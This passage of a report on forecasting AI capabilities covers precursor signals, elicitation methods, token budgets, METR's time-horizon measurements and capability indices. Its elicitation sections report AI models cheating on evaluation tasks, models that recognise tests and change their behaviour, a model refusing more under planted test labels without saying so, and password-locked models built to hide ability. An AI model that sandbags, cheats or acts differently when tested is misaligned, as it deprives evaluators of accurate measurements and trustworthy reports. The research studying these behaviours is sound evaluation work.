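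This figure is less impressive than it sounds. The best threshold on training loss had the same correlation, although it gave far less warning. All 30 runs gained the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so guessing step 6,500 every time would have been off by at most 900 steps. Howe's forecasts were much more precise. After calibration on half the runs, they gave a 300-step range that contained the true time in all 15 of the others.

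The warning time depends on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, made the gap between the head and the ability 2.3 times as long. But across 80 runs, the head consistently formed about 84% of the way to the ability. Howe therefore switched to predicting that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the head formed. If the head formed at step 5,000, for example, the ability would be expected between steps 5,550 and 6,800. In all five runs at a new learning rate, the ability appeared within the predicted range.

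*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) also forecasts when models learn to copy, with an error of 8.7%. Forecasts from 200 randomly chosen attention heads had an error of 42.5%, no better than guessing. The paper presents its result as a counterexample to Baherwani and colleagues' finding that the timing varies at random between runs. Both findings can be right, because chance may determine when a run gains an ability even if someone monitoring that run can forecast it.

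A more general measure might help when nobody knows which component to monitor. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a model's internal representations occupy. On every hard task and at every model size tested, this number fell and then recovered before accuracy rose. Models learned the easy tasks during the fall, so it gave no warning for those. The measure also couldn't show which of several abilities would appear first.

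The evidence on timing comes almost entirely from small models and from copying, an ability whose precursor researchers already knew. Howe found the same order in public models with up to about a billion parameters, but the saved checkpoints were too far apart to test the timing rule. For a frontier model, a developer would need to know the precursor and to train comparison models that can't gain the ability, to measure false alarms.

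### What the methods cost and when they fail

| Method | Main cost | What evaluators need | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | About 3/p attempts to detect a success rate of p | Queries to the model and a way to check answers | Attempts are too expensive, or guesses often succeed |
| Curves through tiny pass rates | Up to 100,000 attempts per problem and model for Hu and colleagues | A series of small models and an automatic checker | Larger models improve faster than the curve |
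| Fine-tuning | 78 to 189 training runs per task for Snell and colleagues | Model weights, checkpoints and training examples | The checkpoints are too far from gaining the ability |
| Extreme-value forecasts | At least a million answers for 10,000 queries when Jones and colleagues used sampling | Queries that resemble real use | Real use includes a rare, risky kind of query that the test lacks |
| Internal precursors | Little to monitor one run, but many runs to calibrate the forecast | Access to the network during training | The precursor is unknown, or also forms for another reason |

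An outside evaluator who can only query a model is limited mostly to repeated sampling and extreme-value forecasts. Both are practical for short answers that a program can check, but much less practical for long tasks that need expert judgement. A developer with access to the weights can use any of the methods. It could start by sampling its existing small models, then use fine-tuning only for tasks on which those models still score zero.

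Fine-tuning can also be dangerous. To forecast an ability such as hacking this way, a developer would have to collect good examples of it, train models to do it, and protect those models from theft. The developer could instead use a harmless task that needs similar skills, but the forecast would then depend on the two abilities appearing at about the same time.

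## Getting a model's full ability out during a test

Even a well-designed test can miss an ability if the testers don't try hard enough to bring it out. If a model fails a task because nobody gave it a working web browser, the failure shows little about what it could do with one. Elicitation means removing such obstacles so that the score comes close to the model's best.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, even if nobody has found that prompt yet. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional would, but not to paste a French-English dictionary into the prompt, because the dictionary supplies the ability.

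Once a developer releases a model, many people start looking for better prompts. METR (2024) therefore advised evaluators to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, as well as what it can do now. Anyone who downloads or steals a model can also fine-tune it. The best result evaluators get today is a forecast of what ordinary users will get once the methods spread and computing becomes cheaper. A successful run that costs $5,000 in computing now will cost $500 if prices fall tenfold.

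### How much a weak test can miss

An early attempt to measure this was by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They compared improvements made after pretraining by calculating

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C.

The gain from an improvement is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. For example, if a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 60% with a new tool, and a model without the tool would need 5 × 10²⁴ training operations to score 60%, the gain is 5.

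| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Fine-tuning it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Agent software called LATS | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 |
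| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |

Most of the improvements studied had a gain of more than 5, and some had more than 20. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a gain of 5 equals a year of growth and a gain of 20 equals nearly two. Evaluators who left out such an improvement could therefore have underestimated a model by a year or two of compute growth, at least on the tasks the improvement helped with.

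These estimates are rough because the researchers ran no experiments of their own, and the published results they used often gave only a minimum for the gain. The gains varied a lot by task. Training a model to follow instructions improved its scores on tests of following instructions as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would, but it didn't help on many other language tests. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their leading models, so evaluators can't expect the same gains from adding them again.

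The low cost of these improvements matters more for forecasting. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so an improvement that used 0.1% as much compute would have cost about $50,000. Many organisations could afford that, even if they could never train such a model.

### Prompts, tools and agent software

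A good prompt describes the task and the tools, and makes clear that no human will help. Without this information, a model may stop to wait for approval, or do half the job and suggest that someone else finish it. METR calls failures like these spurious because a small, general fix removes them and they don't reflect the model's underlying ability. METR recommends, at a minimum, letting the model reason step by step and run commands on a computer, and giving it a way to manage tasks too long for it to read all at once.

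Agent software, also called a scaffold, connects the model to its tools and keeps it working. METR has mostly used two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

Critics suspected that these scaffolds made models look weaker than they would in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products Anthropic and OpenAI built around their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this in February. METR randomly resampled its results many times and counted how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

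This may be because both products mostly serve people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR tested only two models, and it used the ordinary GPT-5 instead of the version OpenAI had tuned for Codex. Still, the result is good evidence that METR wasn't missing much of those models' ability by using simple scaffolds. METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so it is worth trying more than one scaffold.

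### Attempts and token budgets

Giving an agent more tokens for each task can make a much bigger difference. The agent can use them for one long attempt, in which it has time to find and fix its mistakes, or for several shorter ones. Separate attempts help only if something can pick out the successful one, such as a program that checks whether an attack worked.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how models' scores change with their token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. They completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, only with budgets of at least 30 million tokens. On two public software-engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. But on a health benchmark,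 every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work.

By contrast, METR found that raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its score. No single budget is therefore always enough, and evaluators need to plot the score against the budget to see whether the score has levelled off. If it is still rising when the tokens run out, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

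A small budget can also distort a trend, because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in the length of cyber tasks they could complete was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If task length doubled every five months at the smaller budget, it would double about every three months at the larger one. A forecaster who kept using the smaller budget to make comparisons fair would expect dangerous abilities to appear later than they actually would.

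Longer runs can also make a model look better than it is. In July 2026, METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, and recorded the best result reached by each level of spending. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but only because the agents had kept their luckiest measurements. When METR measured their final programs again, the programs were no faster than the starting point. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did make real improvements. Evaluators who take the best of many noisy results should therefore measure it again.

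METR also proposed comparing agents with people by cost. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so evaluators can report the budget at which the two perform equally well. In this experiment, METR estimated that budget to be between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model.

### Fine-tuning and a separate set of practice tasks

Fine-tuning can remove refusals and teach a model to use its tools properly, but it may still leave some ability hidden. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives some ordinary reasons. A model might do best with a strategy that no human would use, so training it to imitate people would hold it back. The model might also need more training examples than the evaluators have.

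Evaluators who fine-tune a model or repeatedly change its prompt may end up fitting their methods to particular tasks. They therefore make these changes on a development set and take the final score from a separate test set.

METR's guidelines let evaluators correct some failures even on the test set. If the model refuses, the software crashes or a bug cuts off the instructions, they can fix the problem and run the task again. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, they can look for better training or tools using the development set, but the same kind of mistake on the test set counts as a failure. Some fixes help with one task but hurt with another, as when a model told to check every step runs out of tokens. Evaluators can correct failures of this kind during the test, or try to fix them beforehand and count any that remain. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses,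 since it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's current procedure. Staff first choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. A model with a 10% chance of completing a task will fail all six runs 53% of the time. After the runs, staff check whether the model had enough tokens, and use language models, keyword searches and manual review to look for cheating. Several people examine the suspicious runs before METR decides the final scores. The runs should take about a day, but because software and tasks break, the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. In its *Autonomy evals guide* (2024), METR had hoped that a small, experienced team could complete the guide's more demanding procedure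 within a month.

Testers need to check for cheating so that they don't count a forbidden shortcut as ability. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs for five models on its cyber tasks, and its automatic monitor may have missed some. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete 11.3-hour tasks half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR considered neither figure robust, so even a careful procedure can end without a usable score.

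### Models that may hold back

The obstacles described so far are unintended flaws in the test. A model might also do worse than it can because its developer trained it to, or because it recognises the test.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning would reveal abilities that a model hides. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

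Good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often recovered the ability in others, even when the researchers had locked the subjects with different passwords.

When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed that model but stayed below their own best, however many examples were used. Reinforcement learning, which requires only a way to score answers, recovered most of the ability in programming. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model started out so weak that it rarely produced a good solution to learn from.

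This is encouraging for tests of abilities that human experts have, because the experts can write good demonstrations, but less so for abilities beyond any expert's. The locked models may also have been unusually easy to unlock, since the researchers had first trained them to do the tasks well. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, recovering the ability took two to four times as many examples.

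A model that recognises a test could also adjust how hard it tries. In November 2026, METR's Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to examine 19 alignment evaluations, which test how a model chooses to behave, and 36 capability evaluations. METR's *Notes* report that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because a setting looks fake or a task looks like a trap. Evaluators can therefore no longer assume that a model treats both kinds alike, though telling them apart doesn't mean that it does worse on either.

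Some direct evidence suggests that recognising a test can lower a model's score. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a METR report on an experiment in which METR planted false labels in some tasks. GPT-5 refused more often when a label suggested a test of dangerous cyber abilities, and it rarely mentioned the label's influence in its final answer. Evaluators can see a refusal and try to remove it, but they would find a deliberately weak attempt much harder to detect.

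Most other evidence concerns behaviour, not ability. Anthropic's auditors found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. For a tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%.

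OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that test awareness can make estimates of misbehaviour too high or too low. In one OpenAI study, models that did better on a test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them. Comparisons across generations may be less reliable, because newer models can recognize artificial settings that older ones did not.

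### Reporting what the test may have missed

The clearest sign of weak elicitation is failure on easy tasks. A model should almost always succeed on the easiest tasks and succeed less often as they get harder, so METR treats a low success rate on fairly easy tasks as a warning sign. Another sign is that a new model follows instructions or uses tools noticeably worse than older models did. When results vary widely between runs of the same task, the cause may be crashes or unclear instructions. If the model scores much higher on the development set than on the test set, the evaluators may have fitted their methods too closely to the development tasks.

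METR recommends that evaluators read every run that scored below the maximum and describe why it did. Suppose a model succeeds in 300 of 600 runs, and the evaluators trace 60 of the failures to refusals and broken tools that they had no time to fix. They should report 50% as the measured score and 60% as the score if the model had succeeded in all 60. If doubling the token budget had raised the success rate from 42% to 50%, they should add that the rate had not levelled off, so even 60% may be too low. They should also report the token budget, the scaffold and any fine-tuning, since the score applies only to that combination.

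METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to improve it. If the first team got a model to complete 5-hour tasks and the second gets it to complete 8-hour tasks, the warning threshold's allowance for better elicitation should have been at least 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6.

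## Extending the trend in the length of tasks AI can finish

Most benchmark scores stop at 100%, so a forecaster can't extend them for long. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling, because a task can always be longer. On a logarithmic scale, the points from GPT-2 to the models of 2026 lie fairly close to a straight line, so a forecaster can extend the line and read off a date for any task length. People disagree about what the line measures and how far ahead to trust it.

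### How METR calculates a time horizon

To measure how long a task is, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task for faults.

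An agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

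t = h ÷ 2^(ln(p/(1 − p))/β).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A 4-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^0.6), or about 35%. For an 80% chance of success, the task must be shorter than the horizon by ln(0.8/0.2)/0.6, or about 2.31 doublings. Halving 120 minutes 2.31 times gives about 24 minutes, so the model's horizon is two hours at a 50% success rate and about 24 minutes at 80%.

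METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. The suite contains about 80 families of similar tasks. METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size (METR, 2026, *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*), so a task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task on its own. To get a confidence interval, METR resamples the families, tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time.

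A model's "time horizon" refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. A model with a 2-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person would. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

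### From a seven-month doubling to 3.6 months

METR published its first trend in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the measurement. It enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, and the times for the rest were estimates.

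The new tasks lowered the estimates for two older models, both versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised those for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. This made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore came from changing the tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

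Within weeks, models were approaching the limit of what this suite could measure, too. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and, after correcting a modelling mistake in March, estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had tested an early version of the model, which Barry, a METR researcher, notes seems to have been notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched on 7 April.

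In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added a second suite of tasks and put the doubling time at 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. Models remained weaker on work that called for judgement.

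Estimates for the strongest recent models vary widely, as METR's two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, converted scores on Anthropic's capability index into task lengths and got 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available, as Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

### From 16 hours to 160

If the horizon doubles every d months, the time it takes to grow from h₁ to h₂ is

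d × log₂(h₂ ÷ h₁).

Going from a 16-hour horizon to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that takes about 12 months, so counting from Mythos Preview's launch in April 2026, a 160-hour horizon would arrive in spring 2027. If it doubles every 7 months, that takes about 23 months, until around March 2028. Under the original paper's trend, the horizon would have reached one working month in 2030.

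The forecaster also has to decide where the trend begins. These are the doubling times from version 1.1, with earlier estimates filling in for the oldest models:

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 16 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 21 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 14 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |

The choice of starting year halves or doubles the predicted wait. A later start captures recent conditions but leaves fewer models to fit, so one unusual release can change the slope of the trend line. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which alone gives a predicted wait of 12 to 18 months.

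Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had found a similar pattern with the older suite, where task length doubled every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Both versions of METR's suite show faster growth in the later years, so the recent rate is the better guide for a forecast one year ahead. It is much less clear that the rate will last three or four years.

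Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart also means assuming that every doubling takes equally long. METR tested this on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes four reasonable curves that fit the more recent version 1.1 results about equally well and give very different forecasts.

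That disagreement becomes visible slowly. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it, the same time, or 10% more.

| Each doubling takes | From 16 to 160 hours | From 16 to 1,600 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 11 months | 18 months |
| The same time | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10% more time | 13 months | 32 months |

After a year, the differences between the three forecasts are still well within the error of any existing measurement. In the first case, however, the doubling times add up to only 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in three years.

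*Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) takes this possibility seriously. An AI that could do everything people can could presumably finish tasks of any length, so growth should eventually become faster than exponential. Nobody has much data on when growth would speed up or how sharply. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, changing this one assumption moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

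Growth could also slow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, base their model on the observation that the horizon and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The model also assumes that spending on compute drives improvements in algorithms, and it implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's. If compute's growth rate halved, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months, and going from 16 to 160 hours would take 24 months instead of 12. The model assumes there will be no runaway in which better software alone speeds up progress. Its premise of a constant rate also looks weaker since version 1.1, in which the horizon grew faster after 2023.

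### What the analysis does to a single horizon

METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions concentrates on Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was then the longest and so depended most on the choice of method. One problem is that the fitted curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A failure where the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success adds ten times as large a penalty to the fit as a failure where it gave 50%. These large penalties make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

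METR demonstrated this by pretending that Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because failures on short tasks no longer flattened the curve. Across the alternative curves that METR tried, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families that METR had left out of the fitting.

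A few tasks can affect a model's measured horizon as much as the curve does. About 15% of the suite is public, and dropping those tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, or almost five hours, because the model had done well on RE-Bench, a set of five research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The scores are therefore probably genuine, and this kind of task happens to suit the model.

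The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. This noise doesn't cancel out among the longest tasks, since some may be there only because their length was overestimated. To correct for this, METR added more noise, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. METR stresses that the result is very uncertain.

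| Analysis of the same Opus 4.6 runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Corrected for noisy human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only, and corrected | 5.3 hours |

All four figures lie inside the published interval of 5 to 66 hours. The difference between 12 hours and 5.3 hours is 1.17 doublings, which would shift a forecast by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. A forecaster who uses the full interval rather than just the central estimate has already allowed for this shift.

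Errors in estimated task lengths affect the trend less than they affect individual models' horizons. If METR had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same, and so would the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while an error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

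The exception is an error that grows with task length. Suppose METR rated 4-hour tasks correctly but rated 8-hour tasks at 16 hours. A model that improved from 4-hour to 8-hour tasks would appear to have doubled its task length twice instead of once, and progress would look twice as fast. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. ErnestScribbler points to a related bias that can't be tested with the public data: more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks.

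The time a task takes people may not track its difficulty for AI evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that it does. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

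This affects where to start the trend. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was about 4 minutes, so a line that begins there counts an easy stretch as rapid progress. But the easy stretch can't explain all of the recent speed. Under version 1.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released that November, had one of 320 minutes. Between those releases, the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months, entirely above the easy stretch.

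### Unrealistic tasks and unrepresentative people

Nathan Witkin argues that METR's tasks don't resemble real work and that its figures for how long the tasks take humans come from a small and biased sample.

METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. Its tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and can be scored by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge that builds up over months. METR's original paper found that agents did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. METR therefore suggests reading a 2-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who knew the project well would often be quicker.

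The horizon also varies with the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Task length can also fail to measure difficulty. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, although price should reflect the hours involved. METR's Thomas Kwa says he does not know why.

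METR's defence is that the trend still carries information, because horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, though from different starting points. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to know whether progress is speeding up. For someone who needs a date, a 40-fold difference in level is 5.3 doublings, or 19 months at 3.6 months each. A forecast for hacking or laboratory planning therefore needs a horizon measured on that kind of task. (Comparisons with real workplaces give much shorter horizons still, and Naam puts OpenAI's internal figure at about 16 minutes for 80% success.)

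METR says that most of the people it hired had attended one of the world's top 100 universities and that they averaged about five years of relevant experience. It accepts that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, which would shorten the measured task lengths and lower the horizons. METR also ignores failed attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But someone who gives up after six hours has at least shown that the task can take longer than that, and ErnestScribbler calculates that counting such attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

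METR argues that consistency matters more than the choice of convention, and that small errors hardly affect a trend through tasks whose lengths vary by a factor of about 10,000. The argument works well for 2019 to 2024 but is weaker for the latest models, whose horizons depend on a few dozen long tasks that very few people have been timed on.

### Is 50% too low a bar?

Few employers would accept a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but at 80% it was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

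METR agrees that a model's 50% horizon doesn't mean people can hand it every shorter task. Some work isn't worth automating below 98% reliability, and in the worked example, the model with a 2-hour horizon would reach 98% only on tasks of about 80 seconds.

METR doesn't report horizons for stricter success rates, such as 99%, because it can't measure them. A 99% horizon would require around 300 very different tasks at each length, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects the stricter ones to follow the same trend.

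That expectation is plausible but less well supported than it looks, because the 80% horizon isn't measured independently. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so progress on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon even if the model has got no worse at easy tasks. This may partly explain Opus 4.5's 27 minutes. With the worked example's slope of 0.6, the same 50% horizon would have given an 80% horizon of 58 minutes.

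For dangerous abilities, a 50% success threshold may even be too strict, since an attacker can often try again. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed third, so it could raise the share of tasks solved from about half to about two-thirds.

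### When models run out of hard tasks

Evaluators need tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes to estimate its horizon. Without enough failures, the results don't constrain the curve at long task lengths. Suppose a model completes all ten of the longest tasks in a suite, each 20 hours long, and the slope is again 0.6. A model with a 100-hour horizon would complete all ten about 11% of the time, and one with a 1,000-hour horizon would do so about 72% of the time. The evaluators couldn't confidently rule out either horizon, even though the two are 3.3 doublings apart, which is a year of progress at the recent rate.

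Even METR's expanded suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in its progress report for February, the month after its release. Adding long tasks had lowered the top of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, but the top of Opus 4.6's interval was more than five times its central estimate.

Lee points out that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the one for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. The doubling could reflect a dramatic acceleration, but it could equally be an artefact of having too few hard tasks, and nobody could tell which from the suite.

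Faster progress makes this worse in two ways. A set of tasks four times as long as the old ones lasts for two more doublings, which is 14 months at the old rate but only about 7 at the new one. Each new set also takes more human work than the last. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks of 64 hours would take 5,760 hours, or nearly three years of one person's full-time work, even if nobody failed. Evaluators are then tempted to estimate the times instead, and errors in those estimates can distort the trend.

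The slope up to 2025 is well established, but the horizons of the newest models are the least certain. Forecasters need these most, because a change in the slope would show there first. Some of the newest models have no published horizon. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had not reported. A planner who waits for the chart to confirm an acceleration could therefore lose several months of warning. It is safer to treat a horizon close to the length of the suite's longest tasks as a minimum, and to plan with the shorter doubling time until results on harder tasks show otherwise.

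## Combining benchmarks into an index and testing for acceleration

A time horizon depends on one suite of tasks, and the strongest models have nearly saturated METR's. Another way to deal with saturation is to combine many benchmarks into a capability index, a single number for a model's general ability. Hard tests can then still distinguish between models that score near the top on easy ones. Analysts extrapolate the index over time, use it to predict scores on tests a model hasn't taken, and check whether progress has sped up, as METR did in its 2026 investigation of Anthropic.

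### One number from many tests

Few models have taken all the same benchmarks, so averaging their scores would penalise any model that happened to take the hard ones. Epoch AI deals with this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Each benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI compares model abilities to chess ratings, and benchmarks to puzzles with their own ratings. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, ignoring missing scores.

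In this invented table, models A and C have no test in common:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | – |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |
| Model C | – | 73% |

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. A's ability is then ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and B's is about 2. Since B scores 50% on the hard test, that test's difficulty is also 2, which puts C's ability at 3. The formula predicts that A would score 27% on the hard test and C would score 95% on the easy one. These two predictions depend on B's scores. If B had scored 60% on the hard test, C's estimated ability would be about 2.6 instead of 3, even with the same score for C.

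Adding the same number to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It found that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

On any one benchmark, a given gain in index points multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. With an invented slope of 0.1, a 14-point gain multiplies the odds by e^1.4, or about 4. A model's score would then rise from 50% to 80% on one benchmark, from 5% to 18% on a second, and from 90% to 97% on a third. A forecaster who looked only at the third benchmark would think progress had nearly stopped.

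Individual scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which covers about six months of progress at 14 points a year.

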